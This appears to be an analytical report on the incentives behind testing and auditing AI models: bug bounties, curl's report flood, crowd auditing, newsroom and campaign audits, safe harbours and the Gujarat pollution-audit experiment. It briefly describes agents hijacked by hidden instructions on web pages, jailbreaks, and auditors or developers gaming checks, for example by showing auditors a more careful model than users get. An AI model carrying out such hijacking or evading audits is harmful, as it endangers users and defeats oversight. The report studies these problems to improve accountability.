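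Suppose each new flaw takes twice as much work to find as the last and pays 50% more. The tester's pay per hour then falls by a quarter with every find, and after four finds it is less than a third of what it was. She would do better to move to a new programme, where the easy flaws haven't been found yet. Maillart and colleagues conclude that testers have strong incentives to do this, and reports to a programme do tail off after its launch. The organisation running the bounty wants as large and varied a crowd as possible, but a larger crowd lowers each member's chance of a reward, which gives testers another reason to leave.

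AI models may hold testers' attention for longer than the software in these data. A developer that replaces its model every few months also introduces new flaws that are easy to find, so each release is a little like a new bounty programme. But testers would then concentrate on the newest models, and an older model that millions of people still use could go untested. Nobody has published comparable data for AI bounties.

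### What AI developers pay for

Until recently, OpenAI usually paid nothing for reports of flaws in how a model behaves. A 2024 copy of its security bounty rules directed people who had found problems with a model to an unpaid feedback form. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a second, public bounty for safety problems and abuse (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*).

The new bounty covers three kinds of flaw:

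- Agents, meaning products that act on a user's behalf, that do something harmful. An example is an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker and sends him the user's private data. Researchers must be able to reproduce this kind of hijacking at least half the time.
- Model outputs and other weaknesses that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason.
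- Ways to get around the company's controls on accounts, such as its blocks on automated use or its suspensions.

OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the company can fix them with a discrete step. The announcement doesn't list reward amounts, but according to Briefly's news summary, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible flaws reported with a clear proposed fix. A researcher who thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of that reward should be willing to spend up to $750 worth of her time. That is plenty for an evening of checking answers against a dosing guide, but a specialist who charges $150 an hour would stop after five hours.

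OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules on content, from its bounty program. But it invites researchers to apply for occasional private campaigns on specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, but it chooses who may look for them. According to its help page, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people enter by application and invitation, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak found in the programme, even after the company has fixed it.

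Keeping a jailbreak secret until the company fixes it is easy to defend, since criminals could use it. But if the finding stays secret after the fix, other developers can't learn from it and users can't judge how serious the problem was. The bounty solves the tester's free-rider problem by paying for her result, and the public then benefits only through whatever repair the company makes.

### Harms outside the scope

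A developer that pays for reports also decides which flaws qualify. Two of the three kinds of flaw on OpenAI's list, leaks of proprietary information and evasion of account controls, mainly threaten the company, which would probably have looked for them anyway. Free-riding is worst for flaws that harm users or third parties.

The requirement for a discrete fix excludes many such flaws. OpenAI might accept a report that the dosing chatbot always gives the wrong dose of one drug, because the error could hurt someone and an engineer could correct it. But no single step will fix a chatbot that is slightly less accurate for elderly patients across hundreds of drugs. The same is true of flattery, a gradual decline in quality, and worse advice for women than for men.

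The 50 percent rule excludes unreliable attacks, which can still do a lot of damage. A hidden instruction that hijacks an agent one time in ten would not qualify, but an attacker who exposed 1,000 agents to it would hijack about 100 of them.

Some of these exclusions have an innocent explanation. Confirming a rare flaw might take hundreds of attempts, compared with a few for a flaw that appears half the time. A company that promised to pay for any bad answer would also receive an enormous number of reports. Somebody has to read them all, and open-source software projects found in 2025 and 2026 that this can take a great deal of work.

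### The cost of sorting reports

Curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would end its bounty for vulnerability reports on 31 January. The bounty had worked well for years. By Stenberg's count, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. But the share of submissions that turned out to be real, once more than 15 percent, fell below 5 percent in 2025.

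Stenberg blamed "AI slop", worthless reports generated with language models, and people who exaggerated their findings. In one sixteen-hour period in January, the team received seven reports and, after a good deal of work, concluded that none described a vulnerability, according to his weekly email of 16 January 2026. The project wrote in its new documentation that the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

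A prize would have this effect once a chatbot can write a plausible report in ten minutes. If one such report in a hundred earns $1,000, the sender makes an average of $10 per report, or $60 an hour. If a maintainer needs two hours at $50 an hour to check each report, and 15 percent of reports are real, the project spends about $670 on checking for every real flaw. At 5 percent, it spends $2,000, which is well above curl's average reward.

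A deposit that reporters get back if the flaw is real would discourage careless reports. With a $20 deposit, a report that has a 1 percent chance of earning $1,000 loses its sender almost $10 on average, while a report with an even chance is still well worth sending. Stenberg has so far rejected the related idea of an entry fee, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

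Events after the bounty ended complicate the explanation. Reports became less frequent in February, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By April, Stenberg was writing in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. The number of reports had risen, however. By late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate, and most were detailed and made with competent use of AI. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that he spent nearly all his working days on them and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

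The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July. From 26 October, Stenberg wants researchers to report all but the most serious flaws publicly, partly so that outsiders can help assess them. The release planned for 14 October will fix twenty-two confirmed vulnerabilities that were still pending in early October. None of them is eligible for a reward.

The flood of reports therefore did not require a bounty, and a bounty alone was not enough to cause one. HackerOne told Stenberg that other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise while curl's reports were soaring. Ending the bounty probably discouraged some bad-faith reporters, but curl is one project, and it changed platforms and AI tools improved at nearly the same time.

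Better reports also take a lot of work to sort. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI tool for finding flaws in open-source code, produced 45 findings about curl. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the matter backwards. Almost every finding was therefore of some use, but the curl team still had to work out which five were urgent.

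Reports about AI models may be harder to sort than reports about code. A maintainer can often check a code report by running a short script to see whether the program fails. A model may give a different answer each time, so the developer has to repeat the test. The developer then also has to decide whether the answer is harmful enough to matter.

### Who pays for the prize

The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies had supported since 2012, funded curl's rewards. It had paid out more than $1.5 million, 80 percent for finding flaws and 20 percent for fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It stopped accepting submissions in 2026 because, HackerOne said, AI was helping people find flaws faster and had upset the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them.

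Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had taken part since 2016, but the pause ended its rewards. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* attributes this to the loss of the fund, not to bad reports, and explains that a volunteer project has no bounty budget of its own. The project still accepts reports and asks companies that depend on Node.js to consider sponsoring a new programme.

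Funding a shared bounty is itself a public good. Each company that uses Node.js would benefit from a bounty that other companies paid for, so sponsors face the free-rider problem instead of testers. AI developers largely avoid this because they own the models and can pay for their own bounties. Anyone who wanted a bounty for the harms that developers leave out of theirs, such as worse advice for elderly patients, would have to find sponsors and would probably also need the developer's help to fix the flaws.

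Stenberg has a similar problem. Many companies build curl into their products, but few pay for support contracts. He would like more of them to pay so the project can hire developers. When flaws become easy to find, people free-ride on those who assess and fix them.

### When paid auditors free-ride

A developer could avoid speculative reports by hiring a crowd and paying its members for each piece of work. Payment gets people to participate, but it doesn't ensure that they make an effort, because each member can collect the fee and leave the careful reading to the others.

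*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a paid crowd to check the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. Software divides the reasoning into short segments and sends each one to several auditors, who may be people, language models or simple programs. Each auditor votes on whether the segment is sound. A person earns a reward for a correct vote and risks a penalty for an incorrect one, and the risk is greater for people with poor records.

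In their example, a correct vote earns 6 units, an incorrect one leads to a penalty of 8 units at most half the time, and honest people make mistakes on 30 percent of segments. An honest auditor therefore earns at least

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.0

units per segment on average. But Huang and colleagues also estimate that 70 to 85 percent of reasoning segments are correct. Somebody who approves everything without reading it is then right 70 to 85 percent of the time, which is at least as often as the honest auditor. By the same formula she earns 3.0 to 4.5 units, for no effort. Her reputation suffers no more than the honest auditor's, since it depends on the share of votes she gets right.

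Huang and colleagues prove that, under the right settings, honest auditors almost certainly profit and malicious ones lose money. In their worked example, however, the malicious auditor always votes wrongly. A lazy auditor who approves everything is usually right, so the example does not show that she would lose money.

Auditors who approve segments without checking them do the most damage when a segment is wrong. Suppose that three auditors vote, the majority decides, and an honest auditor misses an error 30 percent of the time. Three honest auditors will let the error through 22 percent of the time. If one of the three approves everything, that rises to 51 percent. A crowd paid for agreeing with the truth has little reason to look for rare errors. Bounties distort effort in the opposite direction, attracting false alarms because they pay only for alarms.

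As a remedy, Huang and colleagues suggest planting segments with known errors, some obvious and some subtle. Honest auditors should approve fewer segments as the material gets harder, while lazy ones will approve nearly everything at every level. Planted errors also make it possible to penalize laziness directly, but the penalty must be large. If a tenth of segments are plants and 85 percent of the rest are correct, the penalty for approving a plant must exceed about 13 units before honest work pays better than blanket approval, and it must be higher still if careful reading takes any effort.

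Auditors can also free-ride by waiting to see the early votes and then copying the majority. TRUST counters this by having each auditor first submit a coded vote that nobody else can read and that she can't change. The auditors reveal their votes only after everyone has submitted one. This should prevent copying within the system, but it would not stop two auditors from agreeing on their votes by phone or pasting the segment into the same chatbot.

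Huang and colleagues argue for these two defences, but their experiments tested only other parts of the design. In one experiment, they reversed up to 20 percent of the votes. TRUST's accuracy fell from 72.4 to 63.4 percent, while that of a simple majority vote among language models fell from 68.7 to 61.4 percent. They also plotted how reputations and earnings would develop for honest auditors, malicious ones and people who guess at random. In another experiment, 15 doctoral students in computer science audited solutions to ten school-level mathematics problems. On a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the mixed crowd of people and machines scored 0.89 and the students working without TRUST scored 0.77. None of these experiments included an auditor who approved everything or copied other people's votes.

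## How do journalists, researchers and campaign groups choose what to test?

A newspaper can test the dosing chatbot without a bounty, because it pays its own reporters and hopes to earn the money back from readers when it publishes the result. Universities, campaign groups and security firms also fund their own tests but recover the cost in other ways. What each hopes to gain affects which models it tests and which flaws it looks for.

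Users want to know how likely a model is to harm them and how bad the harm would be. The table compares these concerns with the interests of five kinds of watchdog. Those interests are inferred from each watchdog's position, and nobody has measured them.

| Watchdog | What it gains from an audit | What it tends to test | What users may still not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper or broadcaster | Readers and reputation | Famous products, and failures that fit in a headline | How often the failure happens |
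| Academic | Publications and grants | New kinds of flaw, in models that are easy to study | Whether last year's flaw is still there |
| Campaign group | Donations and influence on policy | Harms to the people or cause it represents | Harms outside its cause |
| Security firm | Customers | Flaws that its services can prevent | Flaws for which it has nothing to sell |
| Competitor, or a business in dispute with the developer | Damage to a rival, or evidence for a lawsuit | The rival's weak points | Whether its own product is any better |

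Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, describe a similar division of labour in audits of online platforms. Journalists, civil society groups and affected people usually run the studies that first expose a risk, and these often begin by chance. The Wall Street Journal, for example, set up automated accounts on TikTok after its journalists noticed that the app seemed to draw teenagers into harmful content. Researchers more often change one input at a time to work out how a system behaves. A third kind of study, which often builds on the first two, measures how much harm the system causes. This is closest to what users want to know, but by then the risk is already known.

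### One cost, many readers

Watchdogs can afford audits that no single user would pay for. Suppose a thorough audit of the dosing chatbot costs $5,000, because a pharmacist has to judge hundreds of answers. A parent with $200 at stake would not buy it, but a newspaper with a million readers would spend half a cent per reader. The newspaper captures only a small part of the audit's value, because many people who benefit will never buy the paper, but that part may be enough to cover the cost.

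A newspaper has to expect an audit to produce a story that earns more than the audit costs. Suppose an audit costs $5,000, and a story about a serious flaw is worth $50,000 to the newspaper if the chatbot is famous and $6,000 if it is obscure. A story about a sound chatbot is worth nothing. The famous chatbot is then worth testing if the chance of a flaw is above 10 percent, but the obscure one only if the chance is above 83 percent. If 10,000 people rely on the obscure chatbot, a flaw would cost them $1,000 each, and the chance of a flaw is 20 percent, their expected loss is $2 million. The newspaper still won't run the audit, because the story would earn it only $1,200 on average.

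Journalists, researchers and campaign groups partly serve users when they choose to test famous products, since more people use them, but they serve users less well when they look for striking failures. For example, a screenshot of a chatbot recommending whisky for a crying baby would spread quickly, although hardly any parent would follow the advice. Many elderly patients might take doses that a chatbot had set 10 percent too high, but a table showing this error would attract far less attention.

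Leaving out null results can also make the published results misleading. Suppose a chatbot gives women and men equally good advice, and 20 teams separately test whether it gives women worse advice. If each team uses a common statistical standard with a 5 percent false alarm rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will find a bias that isn't there. If the other teams don't publish, the public sees only the false alarm. A repeat test would probably reveal the error, but academics get as little credit as users do for repeating a test.

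Campaign groups correct some of these biases because they look for harms to people whom others overlook. Deb Raji, whose proposals Stanford HAI described in 2021, points out that companies' internal audits tend to focus on a system's intended users, such as a police department, while outside auditors often represent the people it affects. She proposed a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit first. This would tie audits more closely to reported harm, but it would miss harms that nobody recognises.

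### Broadcasters test the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest recent audits. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and two other qualities without knowing which assistant had produced them. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the 2,709 answers they judged to the shared questions.

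| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

The last column uses the EBU's counts for the question about factual accuracy alone. Including misquotations brings the overall figure to 20 percent.

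Gemini did worst overall by a wide margin because it often cited sources that did not support its claims, or gave no direct source. Yet it had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies. Its lead over Perplexity on that measure is small enough to be chance. Users need sources to check an answer, but someone who mainly cares whether the facts are right would rank the four assistants very differently.

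Broadcasters have a particular reason to care about sourcing. An assistant that attributes a false claim to the BBC damages the BBC's reputation, and one that answers the question itself may keep readers from visiting the BBC's website, so the broadcasters are auditing companies that partly compete with them. The report mentions that the Financial Times has lost 25 to 30 percent of its visitors from search. It also calls for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work, and for policymakers to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' content. According to the EBU (2025), its members are pressing EU and national regulators to enforce existing laws.

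The broadcasters' interests also affected the test conditions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would include. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites removed the blocks during the test. It is unclear whether these conditions made the answers better or worse than users usually get.

The broadcasters took precautions against exaggeration. They based the questions on real audience searches, did not try to trick the assistants, and had project teams check every significant problem that a journalist flagged. They also published results that weakened their case. The BBC had run a similar test before, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in its first round to 37 percent in its second. This fall may overstate the improvement. The organisers had to settle the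 second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

The study also shows how much testing a group of watchdogs can afford. Its 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers, including answers to extra local questions. If each rating took 20 minutes and a journalist's time costs $50 an hour, the ratings alone cost about $51,000. EBU members reach more than a billion people. If only five million of those people heard about the results, the ratings cost about a cent per person.

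The EBU published its study with the BBC of how AI assistants handle news on 21 October 2025, more than four months after collecting the last answer. By 16 October, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, while Gemini's default had not changed. Watchdogs therefore have to weigh the value of careful human ratings, which take months, against the risk that the product will change before they publish.

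### A campaign group grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies rather than their models' answers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel assessed nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

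The index is not an audit in the sense used here. Its scores also reflect matters such as governance and transparency, so they don't certify how safely any model performs in use, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). For example, a parent cannot tell from Anthropic's C+ whether its model gives correct doses for children.

The institute publishes the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. In February 2026 it also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, which it advertises on its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Low grades support that campaign, because evidence that voluntary measures are failing is more useful to an organisation that wants regulation than evidence that they work. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but it gives the institute a reason to prefer low ones.

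News outlets also prefer striking results. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* reported on the previous edition, published in December 2025. The institute had assessed how well eight companies managed risks, not how much harm their products caused.

The institute repeats its index twice a year, which few academics would do. The repetition is worthwhile because the index ranks companies, so each edition gives the press new winners and losers to report. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. According to a news story carried by LexisNexis, xAI responded to an earlier edition with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated reply.

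Academics have examined a less newsworthy subject, the safety information that developers publish about AI agents. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* still highlights an extreme case, Perplexity's Comet browser, which the researchers describe as among the most autonomous, riskiest and least transparent agents they covered. Staufer, one of the researchers, warns that when companies disclose little, vulnerabilities may be discovered only after someone has exploited them.

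### Bans and lawsuits

Watchdogs also face risks that ordinary users do not. A researcher who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to poison someone may violate its terms of service, even if she only wants to know whether its safeguards work. The developer can then close her account, which she may need for her other research. If she sees a 5 percent chance of a ban that would cost her $10,000 in lost work, the expected cost of a $20 audit is $520.

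Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven developers. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney did this most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing images, and gave no warning or reason. It refused refunds to suspended users and blocked their credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

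Lawsuits are a less likely but more serious danger. In the United States, a company could sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that bans getting around technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. This was not a typical case, because the Times was suing the company it was investigating, but other newsrooms may still have taken it as a warning.

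These risks discourage researchers from testing for some of the most important flaws. Longpre and colleagues report that people may test milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, or text instead of more shocking images. Many wait for someone else to go first and then stay within the same limits. Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts, so the public doesn't learn about them. Research has also concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people can download and test without an account, and on OpenAI's models, which are popular and had usage rules that the company often enforced loosely.

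This evidence comes from informal discussions among researchers who had chosen to do safety work. It leaves out anyone who avoided that work because of the risks, so it may understate the problem. It also dates from 2024, and some policies have changed since.

Researchers who keep their accounts may still not know what they are testing. When a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the question or the answer. A developer can also weaken the model for certain users without telling them. In 2026, Anthropic planned to do this for requests related to building advanced language models, and disclosed it only in a long technical document. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who relayed a report in Wired. The restriction was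 not aimed at auditors, but a hidden restriction could lead a researcher to publish results for a weaker model than the one most people use.

### What developers have granted

Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for developers. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow set rules for disclosing their findings. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, universities or other trusted bodies could approve people in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from researchers whose accounts were suspended. Both commitments would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, not just security flaws.

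In response to an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although they found the wording somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research at the time and kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A company can use that right against a critic whose findings embarrass it.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a platform that handles bounty reports, launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research on its AI systems from conflicting terms of service, agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and helps to show that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues. The promise covers research on safety and unintended behaviour as well as security.

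The protection covers only research that watchdogs report to the company, so a journalist who publishes without reporting it first may not be covered. It doesn't mention account suspensions, although the exemption from the terms of service would give a suspended researcher an argument for getting her account back. It also doesn't bind anyone else, such as another firm whose product uses the model. HackerOne has a commercial interest because it sells testing services and gains when more companies invite outsiders to test their systems.

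OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects the members of its network of testers and decides what they work on, and some of them work only five to ten hours a year. In its policy on security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. Some bounties are stricter. For example, everyone accepted into OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

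In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours that cover both lawsuits and account bans. They noted that developers could offer most of this protection by contract, without a new law.

A researcher who finds a flaw has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three accepted anonymous reports, which would be the safest choice for someone afraid of losing her account. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. Someone who finds such a flaw must fill in a different form for each company or leave some uninformed.

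Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required questions that can send one report to many developers and public databases. It accepts reports of every kind of flaw, an approach that draws on the team's 2025 work on disclosure. Someone could therefore report that a model is slightly inaccurate for elderly patients, which OpenAI's safety bounty would probably reject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

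### Researcher access under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers legal rights to data, but it regulates online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including to elections, children and public health. They must also pay for an independent audit every year, whether or not any of their users would choose to investigate them.

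Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request unpublished data from these services to study such risks. A separate provision covers public data, which researchers often need to collect in bulk. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches of the act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data.

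Panigutti and colleagues, who worked at the Commission's research centre, expect the new rights to let outsiders audit more. Researchers with access to a platform's own records could estimate how many people a harm affects, which users need to know and journalists can rarely find out.

Whether these rules cover a chatbot depends on what it does. The act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. A chatbot that searches the web could arguably fit that definition if it had enough users. A dosing chatbot that answers only from what it learned in training would not, however many users it had. The EU's separate AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but these reports do not give researchers access to the conversations in which a chatbot makes mistakes.

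## How do pay and access shape what a commissioned auditor reports?

A commissioned auditor may see records that no journalist or user can, and it can spend weeks on a model because somebody pays for its time. But if the payer is the developer, the auditor has a conflict of interest. In an audit of the dosing chatbot, the developer's influence would build up like this:

1. It chooses the auditor and can pass over firms with a name for strictness.
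2. It agrees the fee and the scope, so it can leave children's doses out of the audit.
3. It controls which version of the model the auditor tests, for how long, and with which internal records.
4. It may have a say in what the auditor publishes.
5. It decides whether to hire the same auditor next year.
6. If the auditor misses a flaw, the 10,000 users lose $1,000 each on average. The auditor loses nothing unless somebody finds out.

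The same conflict of interest exists in financial accounting, food safety and carbon offsets. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They also cited research suggesting that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so the conflict can affect even auditors who never take a bribe.

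Even when every auditor is impartial, a developer can get a misleading result by hiring several and publishing only the most favourable report. Suppose a chatbot is flawed, and each of three auditors independently has a 30 percent chance of missing the flaw. The developer then has a 66 percent chance of receiving at least one report that the chatbot is sound.

### When reputation and liability are enough

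An auditor that hides a flaw risks its reputation. Whether that risk keeps it honest depends on how likely it is to be caught and how much it would then lose. Suppose future work from the developer is worth $100,000 in profit to the auditor, and reporting a serious flaw raises the chance of losing that work by 60 percentage points. Reporting the flaw then costs the auditor $60,000 on average. If there is a 5 percent chance that someone will later expose a false report, exposure must cost the auditor more than $1.2 million for honesty to be more profitable. If the chance is 50 percent, the threshold falls to $120,000.

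A large auditor with hundreds of clients could lose $1.2 million in a scandal, but a start-up with two clients may not be worth that much. Fines and lawsuits add to the possible loss, but like a scandal, they can't take more than a small firm has, and they happen only if someone discovers that the audit was wrong. Users most need an auditor to find hidden flaws, which are also the least likely to come to light later.

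If audited companies hire their own auditors, an auditor may also gain from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues think reputation is a better check on auditors in markets with a few large auditors, but that American experience shows it is not reliable without public oversight.

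### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce the conflict comes from pollution control. In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water.

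Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably submitting readings they had never taken, despite rules that looked strict. The regulator could strip auditors of their certificates for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

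Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new audit system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
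- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings would be repeated.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at plants under the old system so the researchers could compare audit accuracy between the two groups.

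### More honest reports, less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors were especially likely to report readings just below the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
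| Re-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the share of readings within the limit in audits and in re-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance (bottom row). Some auditors still reported falsely, as the remaining difference between 39 and 14 percent shows.

The improvement came from the same auditors reporting more honestly, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one. The auditors evidently knew how to do an honest audit and did so when they had a financial reason to.

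Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by a research network to which the four researchers belong, reports a 28 percent reduction. The change came mainly from water pollution, and the estimated effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

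Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up substantially, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to fear an accurate audit. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases when it was over ten times the limit.

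The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. Even an auditor who faced re-checks would want a reputation for leniency if auditors were not randomly assigned. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

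Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and the polluting plant still pays, but at a fixed fee it can't negotiate. An AI developer could pay for audits on the same terms. It is less certain how well such a system lasts, since the experiment covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

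### What carries over to AI

The finding about motives probably applies to AI too, though the remedy is harder to copy. The finding depends on who hires the auditor and whether anyone checks the work, not on anything specific to pollution.

Re-checks worked in Gujarat because two people with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. An AI model's answers vary, and the error rate an auditor finds also depends on the questions. If a chatbot gets 5 percent of doses wrong and two honest auditors each ask it 100 questions, one could easily find three errors and the other seven, so an accuracy bonus would reward luck. With 2,000 questions, each would usually find between 80 and 120 errors, so a re-check could expose a dishonest report, but the test would cost more. The developer would also have to keep the audited version unchanged and available until the re-checker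 had finished.

Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Few organisations could audit a leading AI developer today, and learning how a company's systems work takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. A developer could then predict its next few audits, but it still couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

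Audited firms can also prepare for inspection. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. A developer could give the auditor a more careful version of its chatbot than the public gets. To catch this, the auditor could repeat some questions through ordinary customer accounts that the developer doesn't know belong to the auditor.

Finally, an honest report has little effect unless someone acts on it. In Gujarat, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. If no regulator, customer or insurer would act on a bad audit of the dosing chatbot, the developer could ignore it.

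### How to pay an auditor whose quality is invisible

Gujarat could compare auditors' readings with re-checks, but a government that hires AI auditors may have no direct way to tell good ones from poor ones. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem with a government that pays private regulators, acting as auditors, to oversee AI companies. A good auditor must spend 1 unit more on tools and staff than a poor one. In the main example, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a poor one never does. Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to invest in safety.

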